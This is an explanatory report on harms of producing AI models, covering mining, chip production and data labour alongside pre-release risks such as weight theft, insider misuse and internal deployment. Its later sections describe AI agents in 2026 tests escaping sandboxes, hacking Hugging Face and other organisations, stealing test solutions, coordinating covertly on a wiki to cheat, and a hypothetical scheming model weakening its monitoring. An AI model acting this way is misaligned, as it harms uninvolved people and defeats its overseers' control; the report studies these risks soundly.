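# Two Ways Building AI Can Do Harm: Dangers Before Release and Costs of Production

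## How an AI model is made and who is exposed along the way

A large AI model is a computer program that a company produces by running an enormous quantity of text, images and other material through specialised chips, then correcting the result until it does useful work. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, runs on models of this kind. Most public argument about these models concerns the effects of their use, such as fraud, lost jobs and bad advice. Two groups of researchers hold that building a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Researchers in AI safety worry that a model could prove dangerous while it is still on the company's own computers. Scholars of AI ethics point to the harm that making a model does to miners, data workers and people who live near data centres, however well the model behaves and even if the company never releases it.

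AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with severe harm from capable AI systems through misuse, misalignment (a system's tendency to act against human intentions) or loss of control. Its researchers study production by asking what a model, or someone who obtained it, could do before its maker has decided whether to release it. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that merely possessing such a model can endanger the public. The field has a fairly definite scope. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They leave out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered, and present the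 report as a complement to assessments that include them.

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with justice, accountability and power in how people make and use AI. Its researchers ask who supplies the minerals, water, writing and labour for production, on what terms, and who gains. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) treats the environmental and labour burdens as parts of one pattern. She argues that the countries that lead in AI create the demand, and that the burdens fall largely on countries at the edge of the industry. Her cases are Argentina, which supplies the United States, and Madagascar, which sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea and sells data work to France.

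### Minerals, chips and power

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of an AI system into stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. They add that the stages overlap and that different firms sometimes carry them out. Research on supply chains starts earlier, with mining.

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the computing because they can perform many calculations at once. In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) found 32 elements in one GPU, Nvidia's A100. Heavy metals made up about 90% of the hardware, and precious metals were present only in traces. Mining such materials exposes miners and people living near the mines to harm. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists habitat destruction, water pollution and carbon emissions at this stage, and the materials it names include cobalt from the Democratic Republic of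 Congo, lithium, tantalum and rare earths.

Tantalum mining shows how bad conditions can be. The metal comes from an ore called coltan, and the Rubaya mines in eastern Congo supply over 15% of the world's tantalum. In January 2026 a landslide buried several of these mines and killed at least 200 people, according to the rebel authorities who control the site (The Independent, *At least 200 killed in coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo*). A United Nations report found that the rebels, the Rwanda-backed group M23, earn at least $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan trade, so the people exposed include those living with the war as well as the miners. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), the campaign group Global Witness forecasts that growing demand from AI and data centres could make these harms worse. AI accounts for only part of the demand for tantalum, which is also used in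 smartphones and aircraft engines.

Factories then turn the refined materials into chips and circuit boards. Their workers handle lead, nickel and brominated flame retardants, which *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* identifies as a source of toxic exposure. The plants cluster in parts of East Asia, the United States and a few European countries, according to the literature review in *Expert Assessment* (2025), and people in those regions live with the chemical waste.

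Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated what it costs the environment to make a card, from the mine to the factory gate. They collected the specifications of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024 and applied a simple sum to each:

carbon cost of a card = (processor area × carbon per cm²) + (memory × carbon per gigabyte) + a fixed amount for the board, casing and transport

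Their values give about 196 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for a card with 8 cm² of processor and 80 gigabytes of memory, three quarters of it from the memory. This estimate is rough because the processor value comes from Intel chips of 2016–2017, and making newer chips, which have finer circuits, emits more carbon per square centimetre. The memory value assumes average densities from 2015 to 2021. The trends are more certain than the amounts. Carbon emissions from making a card rose over the period, while the depletion of metals stayed mostly flat. Morand and colleagues could not estimate toxicity or water use because recent, good-quality open data do not exist, so this kind of accounting is weakest on some of the harms nearest to factory workers and their neighbours.

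The finished cards go into data centres, large buildings full of networked computers that need electricity and, often, water for cooling. Tubaro cites International Energy Agency figures that put data centres at around 20% of metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in the US state of Virginia. Those shares cover all data centres, whatever they compute. People who share a grid or a water supply with a data centre are exposed to its demands, and some operators have built in dry areas. The water used per unit of electricity also varies by site. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which estimates the environmental impact of one developer's own models, assumes 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour at one of the developer's two computing clusters and 3.1 litres at the other. The carbon emissions affect people everywhere.

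### Data and the people who prepare it

While the hardware is being set up, developers gather the model's training data, much of it from the internet. Writers and artists are exposed because developers may copy their work without permission, and private individuals are exposed because the data may include details about them. Developers then filter the data. Bengio and colleagues explain that filtering can reduce copyright and privacy violations and remove examples containing dangerous knowledge. If the filters miss some of those examples, the model may learn from them how to help someone make a weapon, which could endanger people who appear nowhere in the data.

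Filtering and labelling take a lot of human effort. People are paid to do this data work, which also includes rating and writing the material that companies use to train and test models. For a speech-recognition system, for instance, some workers record their own voices, while others transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's mood or background noise. Once a model exists, workers check its answers, and some of them try to provoke harmful ones so that the developer can correct them, which is called red-teaming.

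Tubaro reports that most of these workers are not formally employees. They find work through online platforms that treat them as independent contractors and hire them for one task at a time. Many live in lower-wage countries such as India, Kenya and Venezuela. They risk low pay, no job security and no social protection, and those who look for harmful output also have to read or watch it. A business estimate she cites puts the market for such services at $3.77 billion in 2024 and $17.10 billion by 2030. Such forecasts may be unreliable, but this one gives no reason to expect the work to disappear soon.

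### Training, testing and use inside the company

The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. The weights start out useless, so in pretraining the developer's software presents the network with billions or trillions of examples, compares its output with the right answer (in a language model, typically the next piece of text), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining a leading model may occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

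Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A thief who takes the weights gets the model's abilities without that expense, which exposes whoever the thief then chooses to attack. The model acquires its abilities through training rather than having them written in by hand. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even for someone who knows the whole set-up. A company may therefore have a model with a dangerous ability for a while without knowing it.

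Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task, the developer's software scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores may come from human judgements, which again involve data workers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A score can be a poor measure of what the developer wants. If a model can pass the tests by tampering with them, and the software doesn't detect it, training will reinforce the tampering.

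The risk is greater when the model is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. An agent uses tools, so it might search the web, write files, run programs or hand tasks to other agents. Developers train agents by letting them act, normally in a sandbox, an environment that restricts their access to the outside world. If the sandbox has a flaw, an agent in training could reach other people's computers and harm their owners.

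Evaluation is the systematic testing of a model's abilities, weaknesses and likely effects. Developers test at intervals throughout training and again before release, for example with questions about biology or exercises in breaking into computers. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. To measure a model's full abilities, evaluators may run a version without its safety restrictions, and that version has to be kept secure.

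Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch in 2023. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. A model used internally may have access to the company's code, its security controls and the systems that train its successors. Delaney and colleagues fear sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse by an insider, and unauthorised copying of the weights by a person or the model. The public is exposed to these risks and may not know that the model exists.

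Release, which many writers call public or external deployment, makes the model available outside the company that built it. The company may keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Users and the people they affect are now exposed too. Production continues after release, as developers update the model and data centres replace their chips with faster ones, which creates more electronic waste and more demand for mined materials.

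### Harm, wrong, risk and externality

From here on, this report uses four words with fixed meanings. A harm is a setback to someone's interests. For example, a factory harms a machinist if it pays her less than it promised and she falls behind on her rent.

A wrong is a violation of what someone is owed, whether or not it leaves them worse off. Suppose the same factory withholds overtime pay from a man who would have earned even less in any other job open to him. Taking the job left him better off, but the factory still wronged him because it owed him the money.

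Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer with a faulty lock puts the people nearby at risk, even if it goes years without an accident. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 a year and an escape would kill 500 people, the expected toll is half a death a year. A machine that reliably killed one person every two years would have the same average, so it helps to state the probability and the severity separately.

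An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it. An outbreak from the laboratory would first reach the families who live beside it, who never agreed to its research and draw no salary from it. The machinist's missing wages are not an externality, because she has a contract with the factory.

Pre-deployment process risk is the chance of serious harm from a model's capabilities or behaviour while a company trains, tests, stores or internally uses it. Extractive harm is a burden that AI production imposes on people or places that supply one of its inputs, on unequal terms, while most of the gain goes elsewhere. Both names are analytical labels; researchers mostly write about extraction, internal use and risks before public deployment.

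## Dangers that arise before a model is released

Pre-deployment process risk can affect people anywhere, including those who have never dealt with the company developing the model. For example, an agent in training could break out of its sandbox and disable a hospital's computers, endangering patients before the company has released anything.

Pre-release dangers are distinct from pre-deployment testing, which is a procedure for finding out how dangerous a model is. The dangers exist whether or not anyone tests for them, and a badly contained test can add to them. They exclude harm that users do with a released model, such as a customer attacking a bank, but include the same attack by an employee using an unreleased model. Ordinary workplace hazards, such as an electrician burning his hand in a data centre, don't count either, because the model plays no part in them.

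The word "pre-deployment" can confuse, since many writers also call internal use a deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out models that customers can also use. It instead counts any model that does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains the company's core infrastructure. The disagreement matters when a company releases a model but keeps a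 version with fewer safeguards for its staff. Outsiders never get that version, and tests of the public one reveal little about the internal version's dangers.

### METR's argument against testing only at release

In a January 2025 essay, METR argues against treating a model's release as the moment when danger begins. The argument starts with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through clinical trials before selling them, because these products mainly endanger the people who buy and use them.

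METR argues that AI does not fit this pattern, because malicious users and mass adoption do not account for most of its dangers. A company can endanger people who are not its customers by possessing a powerful model or using one internally. Those people are already exposed by the time the company tests the model for release, so the test comes too late to protect them.

The case that models can be dangerous before release depends mostly on the claim that possession alone can endanger outsiders. In 2025, METR defended this claim more by analogy than by evidence. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wants the same for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The analogy holds only for models with those capabilities, because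 a stolen copy of a weak model gives the thief very little. The argument therefore grows stronger as models improve.

METR still considers testing before release necessary. It can keep criminals from using a company's service for cyberattacks, and it can stop knowledge of weapons of mass destruction from spreading to large numbers of people. METR's complaint is mainly about timing. It asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Some testing now happens earlier. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use, which included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. But even an early review can't cover what an agent does during its own training.

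Kwon and Casper find that recent AI legislation makes the assumptions METR criticises, and they think legislators took these from product regulation. Product rules tend to assume that development ends before deployment begins and that the risk comes from external use, but they don't have to. Drug companies in the United States submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, and government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants.

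### Theft, misuse by insiders and unintended goals

METR names three ways in which an unreleased model could harm the public: theft, misuse by employees, and models that pursue unintended goals.

RAND, a research institute whose 2024 report on weight theft shaped most later work, calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". Someone who steals them avoids the cost of training, and the developer loses control of the model. Developers adjust a chatbot's weights so that it refuses some requests, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. Delaney and colleagues add that the thief could use the model to do AI research. METR also includes the theft of research methods, which a rival could use to build a new model without stealing the existing one.

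An insider could do harm without stealing anything. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research, and METR worries that employees could misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. This might take very little effort. Staff with the right permissions can edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who uses it to tell the model always to act in his interest. They also mention a mild real case involving a released model, Grok 3. Press reports, which an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI seemed to confirm, described a system prompt that told the model to ignore sources mentioning Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An employee with access to training could go further and plant a hidden behaviour that persists in later models.

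A model could also cause harm without anyone instructing it to. METR fears that an agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Stix and colleagues describe two ways such goals could arise. Developers may mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that score the model. Or a model may behave well throughout training for a reason that doesn't carry over to real work, for example because it has learned to please its human raters. A test just before release could miss both problems, and it would come too late to prevent any damage done during training.

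Unexpected abilities make these dangers harder to prevent. Developers choose their security, access rules and monitoring for the model they think they have, but the actual model may be more dangerous. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies learn much of what their models can do by using them at work, and so discover some safety problems only after something has gone wrong. A developer that finds a dangerous ability late may also be unable to respond quickly, because an ability can appear within a training run of a few weeks, while the most secure facilities take years to build. METR therefore recommends forecasting what a planned model will be able to do, and not building it if existing safeguards couldn't handle it.

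### Why stored weights stay dangerous

METR also argues that training a model is much harder to reverse than selling it or using it internally. If a company takes a model off public sale, malicious customers lose access to it, and stopping internal use ends the dangers from that use. After training stops, the weights remain, and someone may steal them for as long as they exist. The company could delete them, but it would lose a very expensive asset, and deletion would not affect a copy already stolen.

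A company can stop using a model internally and still be left with its effects. For example, the model may already have written flawed code for the company's security systems or helped produce the training data for its successor.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk of theft builds up. Suppose a company keeps an unreleased model for five years, and thieves have a 2% chance of taking the weights in any one year. The chance of getting through a single year without a theft is 0.98. The chance of getting through five in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.904, so:

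chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

Suppose the company first tests the model at the end of the fifth year, just before release. The test can't reduce the 9.6% risk that the public has already run. If thieves took the weights in the third year, they still have them, whatever the result. If the company had instead tested the model in the first week and responded by tightening security until the yearly chance fell to 0.5%, the five-year chance would have been about 2.5%.

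Five years is a long time to hold back a model. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months, and over that period the same 2% a year gives only about a 1% chance of theft. Most of the danger would then come after release, since a company that serves customers from its own computers still stores the weights. The calculation therefore strongly supports protecting weights from the day they exist, but gives weaker support to the idea that theft is mainly a problem before release. It also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, whereas thieves would probably try hardest while the model was ahead of its rivals, which would make the early months more dangerous than average.

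### What security levels aim to stop

The lowest yearly chance of theft a company can achieve depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The RAND report identified 38 ways of attacking them and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises by the attacker each should defeat. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 should hold against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and SL5 should withstand most of their top-priority operations.

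Reaching SL5 would change how a company works. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack. Under the draft, the company would cut its development network off from all outside networks and keep the weights in a further enclosure inside it. The enclosure would run only approved code, and its outgoing connections could physically carry only a limited amount of data. Because the weights of a leading model make a very large file, this limit could prevent a theft even after every other defence had failed. Employees would need intensive vetting, and two people would have to authorise critical operations.

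Actual security seems to fall well short of this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that no public statement confirmed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its more dangerous models. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes, but not by states using new methods. Anthropic expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI progress accelerated sharply.

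Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, because they expect AI to be doing much of AI research by then. At that point, a model would be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, and foreign governments would have a strong motive to steal or sabotage it. The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider threat. It contains no defences designed specifically against such a model, although many of the measures against states would also obstruct it.

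### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues examine what could go wrong if companies use very advanced models internally without proper oversight. They focus on two scenarios, loss of control and an undetected concentration of power. Both start with a company using AI to automate its own research.

Automation could speed up progress because each improved model would help to build the next. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year developers need only a third of the computing power to train a model to the same standard. If automated researchers raised the improvement to ninefold a year, a company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3. The rate of progress would double, not triple as Stix and colleagues say, because the gains compound. Tripling the rate would take a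 27-fold improvement each year and would cut the time to four months. In either case, human overseers would have less time to examine each model before the next one replaced it.

Developers could lose control of one of these models if it is scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In their example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model first cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it more autonomy and computing power. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. The model gets better results when it quietly works around them, and training rewards those results, which makes it more likely to avoid oversight in future. Eventually it hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring and sabotages safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone notices, copies may be running throughout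 the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

The example relies on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. A system with almost any ambitious goal will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. It might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if it has no desire for power. Researchers have seen some incompetent scheming by leading models in controlled experiments, so models can produce the behaviour, but the experiments don't show that they could keep it up for months against people who were looking for it.

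The other scenario doesn't require a misaligned model. A company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a model that does exactly what they ask. If research advances through better software alone, the company doesn't have to build new data centres that outsiders could notice. The group could use the model for persuasion, cyberattacks or strategic planning, and could come to influence a government that depended on the company's systems. In the extreme case, they might attempt a coup. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan, but Stix and colleagues fear that AI could do much of their work.

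Safeguards against one scenario might not help with the other. Better alignment would reduce the chance of losing control to a model, but a perfectly obedient model would be more useful to people planning to seize power. Rules about who may use the model, and monitoring that the leadership can't switch off, would do more to stop them.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues sort the dangers in a more practical way, for the people who have to report on them. They distinguish models that misbehave autonomously from insiders who misuse their access. Either could cause the sabotage, misuse or copying of weights that they fear, but only with means, motive and opportunity. A company can therefore argue that a model is safe to use internally by showing that at least one of the three is missing. The table paraphrases some of the evidence they would like companies to provide.

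| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own | Its skill at research and hacking, and its ability to hide what it is doing | Its behaviour when it appears to be unobserved | Its permissions, and how well people monitor it |
| An employee or contractor | The extra help it gives compared with public models | Security vetting and past violations | The number of people with access, and the logging of their use |

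Some of these arguments will last longer than others. A company that argues its model lacks the means to cause harm will lose that defence as models become more capable. The argument that a model has no opportunity to cause harm is stronger if experts regularly try to get around the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access could cause harm if it were inclined to. But motive is hard to measure, since a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

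The taxonomy leaves out some of what worries METR. Delaney and colleagues exclude outside hackers, unless they work with an insider, because they think an internal model is no easier to steal than a released one and possibly harder. They also exclude accidental failures such as faulty code. They ask a company to prove only that internal use adds no meaningful risk to what public models and other tools already create. This standard makes sense for a company deciding whether to use one more model, but it could become too lenient over time because each dangerous model that reaches the public raises the baseline for the next.

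### Are these risks speculative, and does confinement or secrecy reduce them?

Sceptics can fairly call much of this conjecture. Stix and colleagues describe part of their own account as speculative, because outsiders know little about how companies use models internally. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how severe AI's risks may become, and that systematic data on harm remain limited for most of those risks. Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself expect diminishing returns to slow the process.

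The objection applies to some claims much more than to others. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that models from the two companies hacked outside companies during internal tests in 2026, so METR's claim that an internally used model can harm outsiders no longer rests on analogy. The main reasons to expect theft of model weights are their value and the known abilities of state hackers. A model taking over a company, or helping a few people take over a country, remains hypothetical. Anyone who uses the hacking incidents as evidence for those scenarios has to explain how a contained failure would grow into an irreversible one.

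Surveys of expert opinion provide only limited evidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The sample was small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part and some participants came through personal recommendations. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would keep their best research models internal, half expected them to do so and a fifth expected public release, often because companies need revenue and need to impress investors.

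Another objection is that a model, even if dangerous, is still safer inside a company than outside it. There is good evidence for this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts models whose weights anyone can download with Anthropic's Claude, which runs under the company's supervision. Anthropic detected people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. Nobody has the same control over a model running on a user's own computer, and the user can remove its safeguards. Anthropic also decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because wide access to its hacking abilities could have led to more attacks.

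Confinement reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but companies rarely use a confined model under the same conditions as a released one. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards, permission to change code and the ability to start training runs, and that one internal system may direct several others with little human supervision. A customer's chatbot usually has none of these powers. A company that withholds a model may therefore reduce the danger from outsiders but increase the danger from insiders and the model itself by giving them more access. METR's argument holds despite the objection, because it requires only that an unreleased model can be dangerous, not that it is more dangerous than a released one.

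Secrecy also offers some protection. METR concedes that thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. Charnock and colleagues add that publishing details of safeguards could help attackers, or misaligned models, get around them, and that news of rapid internal progress could push competitors to hurry. But secrecy does little against employees who already know about the model, and nothing against the model's own behaviour. It can also leave the public unprepared. METR gives the example of a system that makes completely realistic images. People who don't know it exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of the images they see.

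Outsiders can also find faults that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued after OpenAI's models attacked his company that no single firm "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Delangue has an interest in openness because his business depends on people sharing models, but Rein's findings support him on this point.

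Companies can benefit from outside scrutiny without publishing everything. METR compares the problem with a newly discovered software flaw, which researchers report without announcing it to everyone at once. It wants companies to explain publicly how they decide to build, test and use more powerful models, and to disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted reviewers. Delaney and colleagues would keep information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious employee how to avoid them.

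## What went wrong inside AI companies in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Meta found that its systems had done the same, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In February and March, before the most serious of these incidents, METR had examined risks at four AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

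### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. The company had been measuring their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which models look for flaws in software and exploit them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype drove most of the activity.

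For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters that block such activity in its products. It intended the models to stay in a sandbox, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, and took them from its database. OpenAI believes the models were only trying to find a solution to the test. If so, the incident supports METR's worry about unintended goals, because nobody asked the models to steal from another company. It gives less support to the scenario in which a model works secretly against its developer for months.

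IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. They opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the ExploitGym or CyberGym benchmarks. Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or software.

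The damage to Hugging Face's own systems was greater. OpenAI's August investigation found that agents had run code on dozens of the company's servers and taken full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The agents exposed some private data and the credentials for an internal messaging system, and some of them copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's staff then had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, so the figure isn't an estimate of what the attack cost.

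The agents also got into one account on each of four other online services. They used two of the accounts during the attack and only read the contents of the other two. For Hugging Face's users, the incident was mostly a near miss. Developers download models and software from the site, so an intruder with this much access might have tampered with files that later ran on their computers. Hugging Face found no sign of such tampering.

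OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, they found that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Some had received impossible tasks and used the messages to look for ways to cheat. A company that plans only for a single misbehaving agent could therefore underestimate the danger to outsiders.

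OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the last action that Hugging Face traced. It later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. The weights apparently still exist, so the company has to keep guarding them.

### Other outside systems that OpenAI's models entered

The attack led OpenAI to search its records for similar cases. By 1 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It was still working through about 50 million gigabytes of data, and Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

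The number of organisations notified is not a count of successful break-ins. OpenAI began with cases in which a model may have bypassed an organisation's security or made an online service harder to use, and cases in which misaligned behaviour had harmed a website or service, according to criteria quoted in thezvi's commentary *What Also Happened*. Larger figures deserve more caution. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of which may turn out to be harmless.

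Some of the known cases were minor. In one, outside researchers discovered, and CBS News reported, that OpenAI's agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, some about cheating on tests, and posed as one of the site's administrators. The wiki's owners lost control over part of their site.

Other cases may be much worse. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The complaint also covers incidents involving Australian government websites, the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. If the health claim is true, patients with no connection to OpenAI lost some privacy because of a test.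 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to an OpenAI technical report cited by CBS News, the company's agents also raised their own access rights in software it hosted and attacked its internal networks more than once. No outsider lost anything in these attacks, but they are closer than the Hugging Face incident to the loss of control that Stix and colleagues fear. METR and Redwood did not assess them because they happened outside the period covered by the records OpenAI provided.

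Nearly all these incidents happened in training or testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case during limited internal use, in which a model posted its results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added safeguards before restoring access.

### Outside systems that Anthropic's models entered

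Anthropic's models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed four cases by 10 September. Anthropic gave more details in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the filing, four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they are probably the same four cases Anthropic had disclosed by September.

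In the worst incident, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task and gained administrator access to another organisation's system. It changed some settings and opened one person's private data, and the organisation temporarily lost control of its system. The filing names neither the organisation nor the person. Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to avoid human oversight or had worked together.

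Human error contributed to these cases. Anthropic was running the tests with an outside partner, and a mistake left the models with internet access they should not have had. Even flawless alignment work would not have prevented that mistake. But the models' behaviour mattered too, because a model that stopped when it couldn't complete a task would have done much less with the access.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security tests. At both companies, models with strong hacking skills responded to an impossible task by looking for help outside the test, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company. These conditions are unusually dangerous, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave during ordinary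 office work.

Anthropic responded to its incidents by suspending some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and pausing the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Suspending a test removes the danger of running it, but the company then knows less about what the model can do.

### A dangerous ability discovered during development

A company can also find that a model is more dangerous than it expected before the model has harmed anyone. On 7 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on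 them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. It tested Astra for several days and at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

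The case supports the argument for testing early, although nobody outside OpenAI lost anything and Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. By the time OpenAI recognised the danger, some staff or automated systems were already working with Astra under controls that the company now considered too weak, and it had to pause that work. If a thief had taken the weights in July, the company would not have known how serious the loss was.

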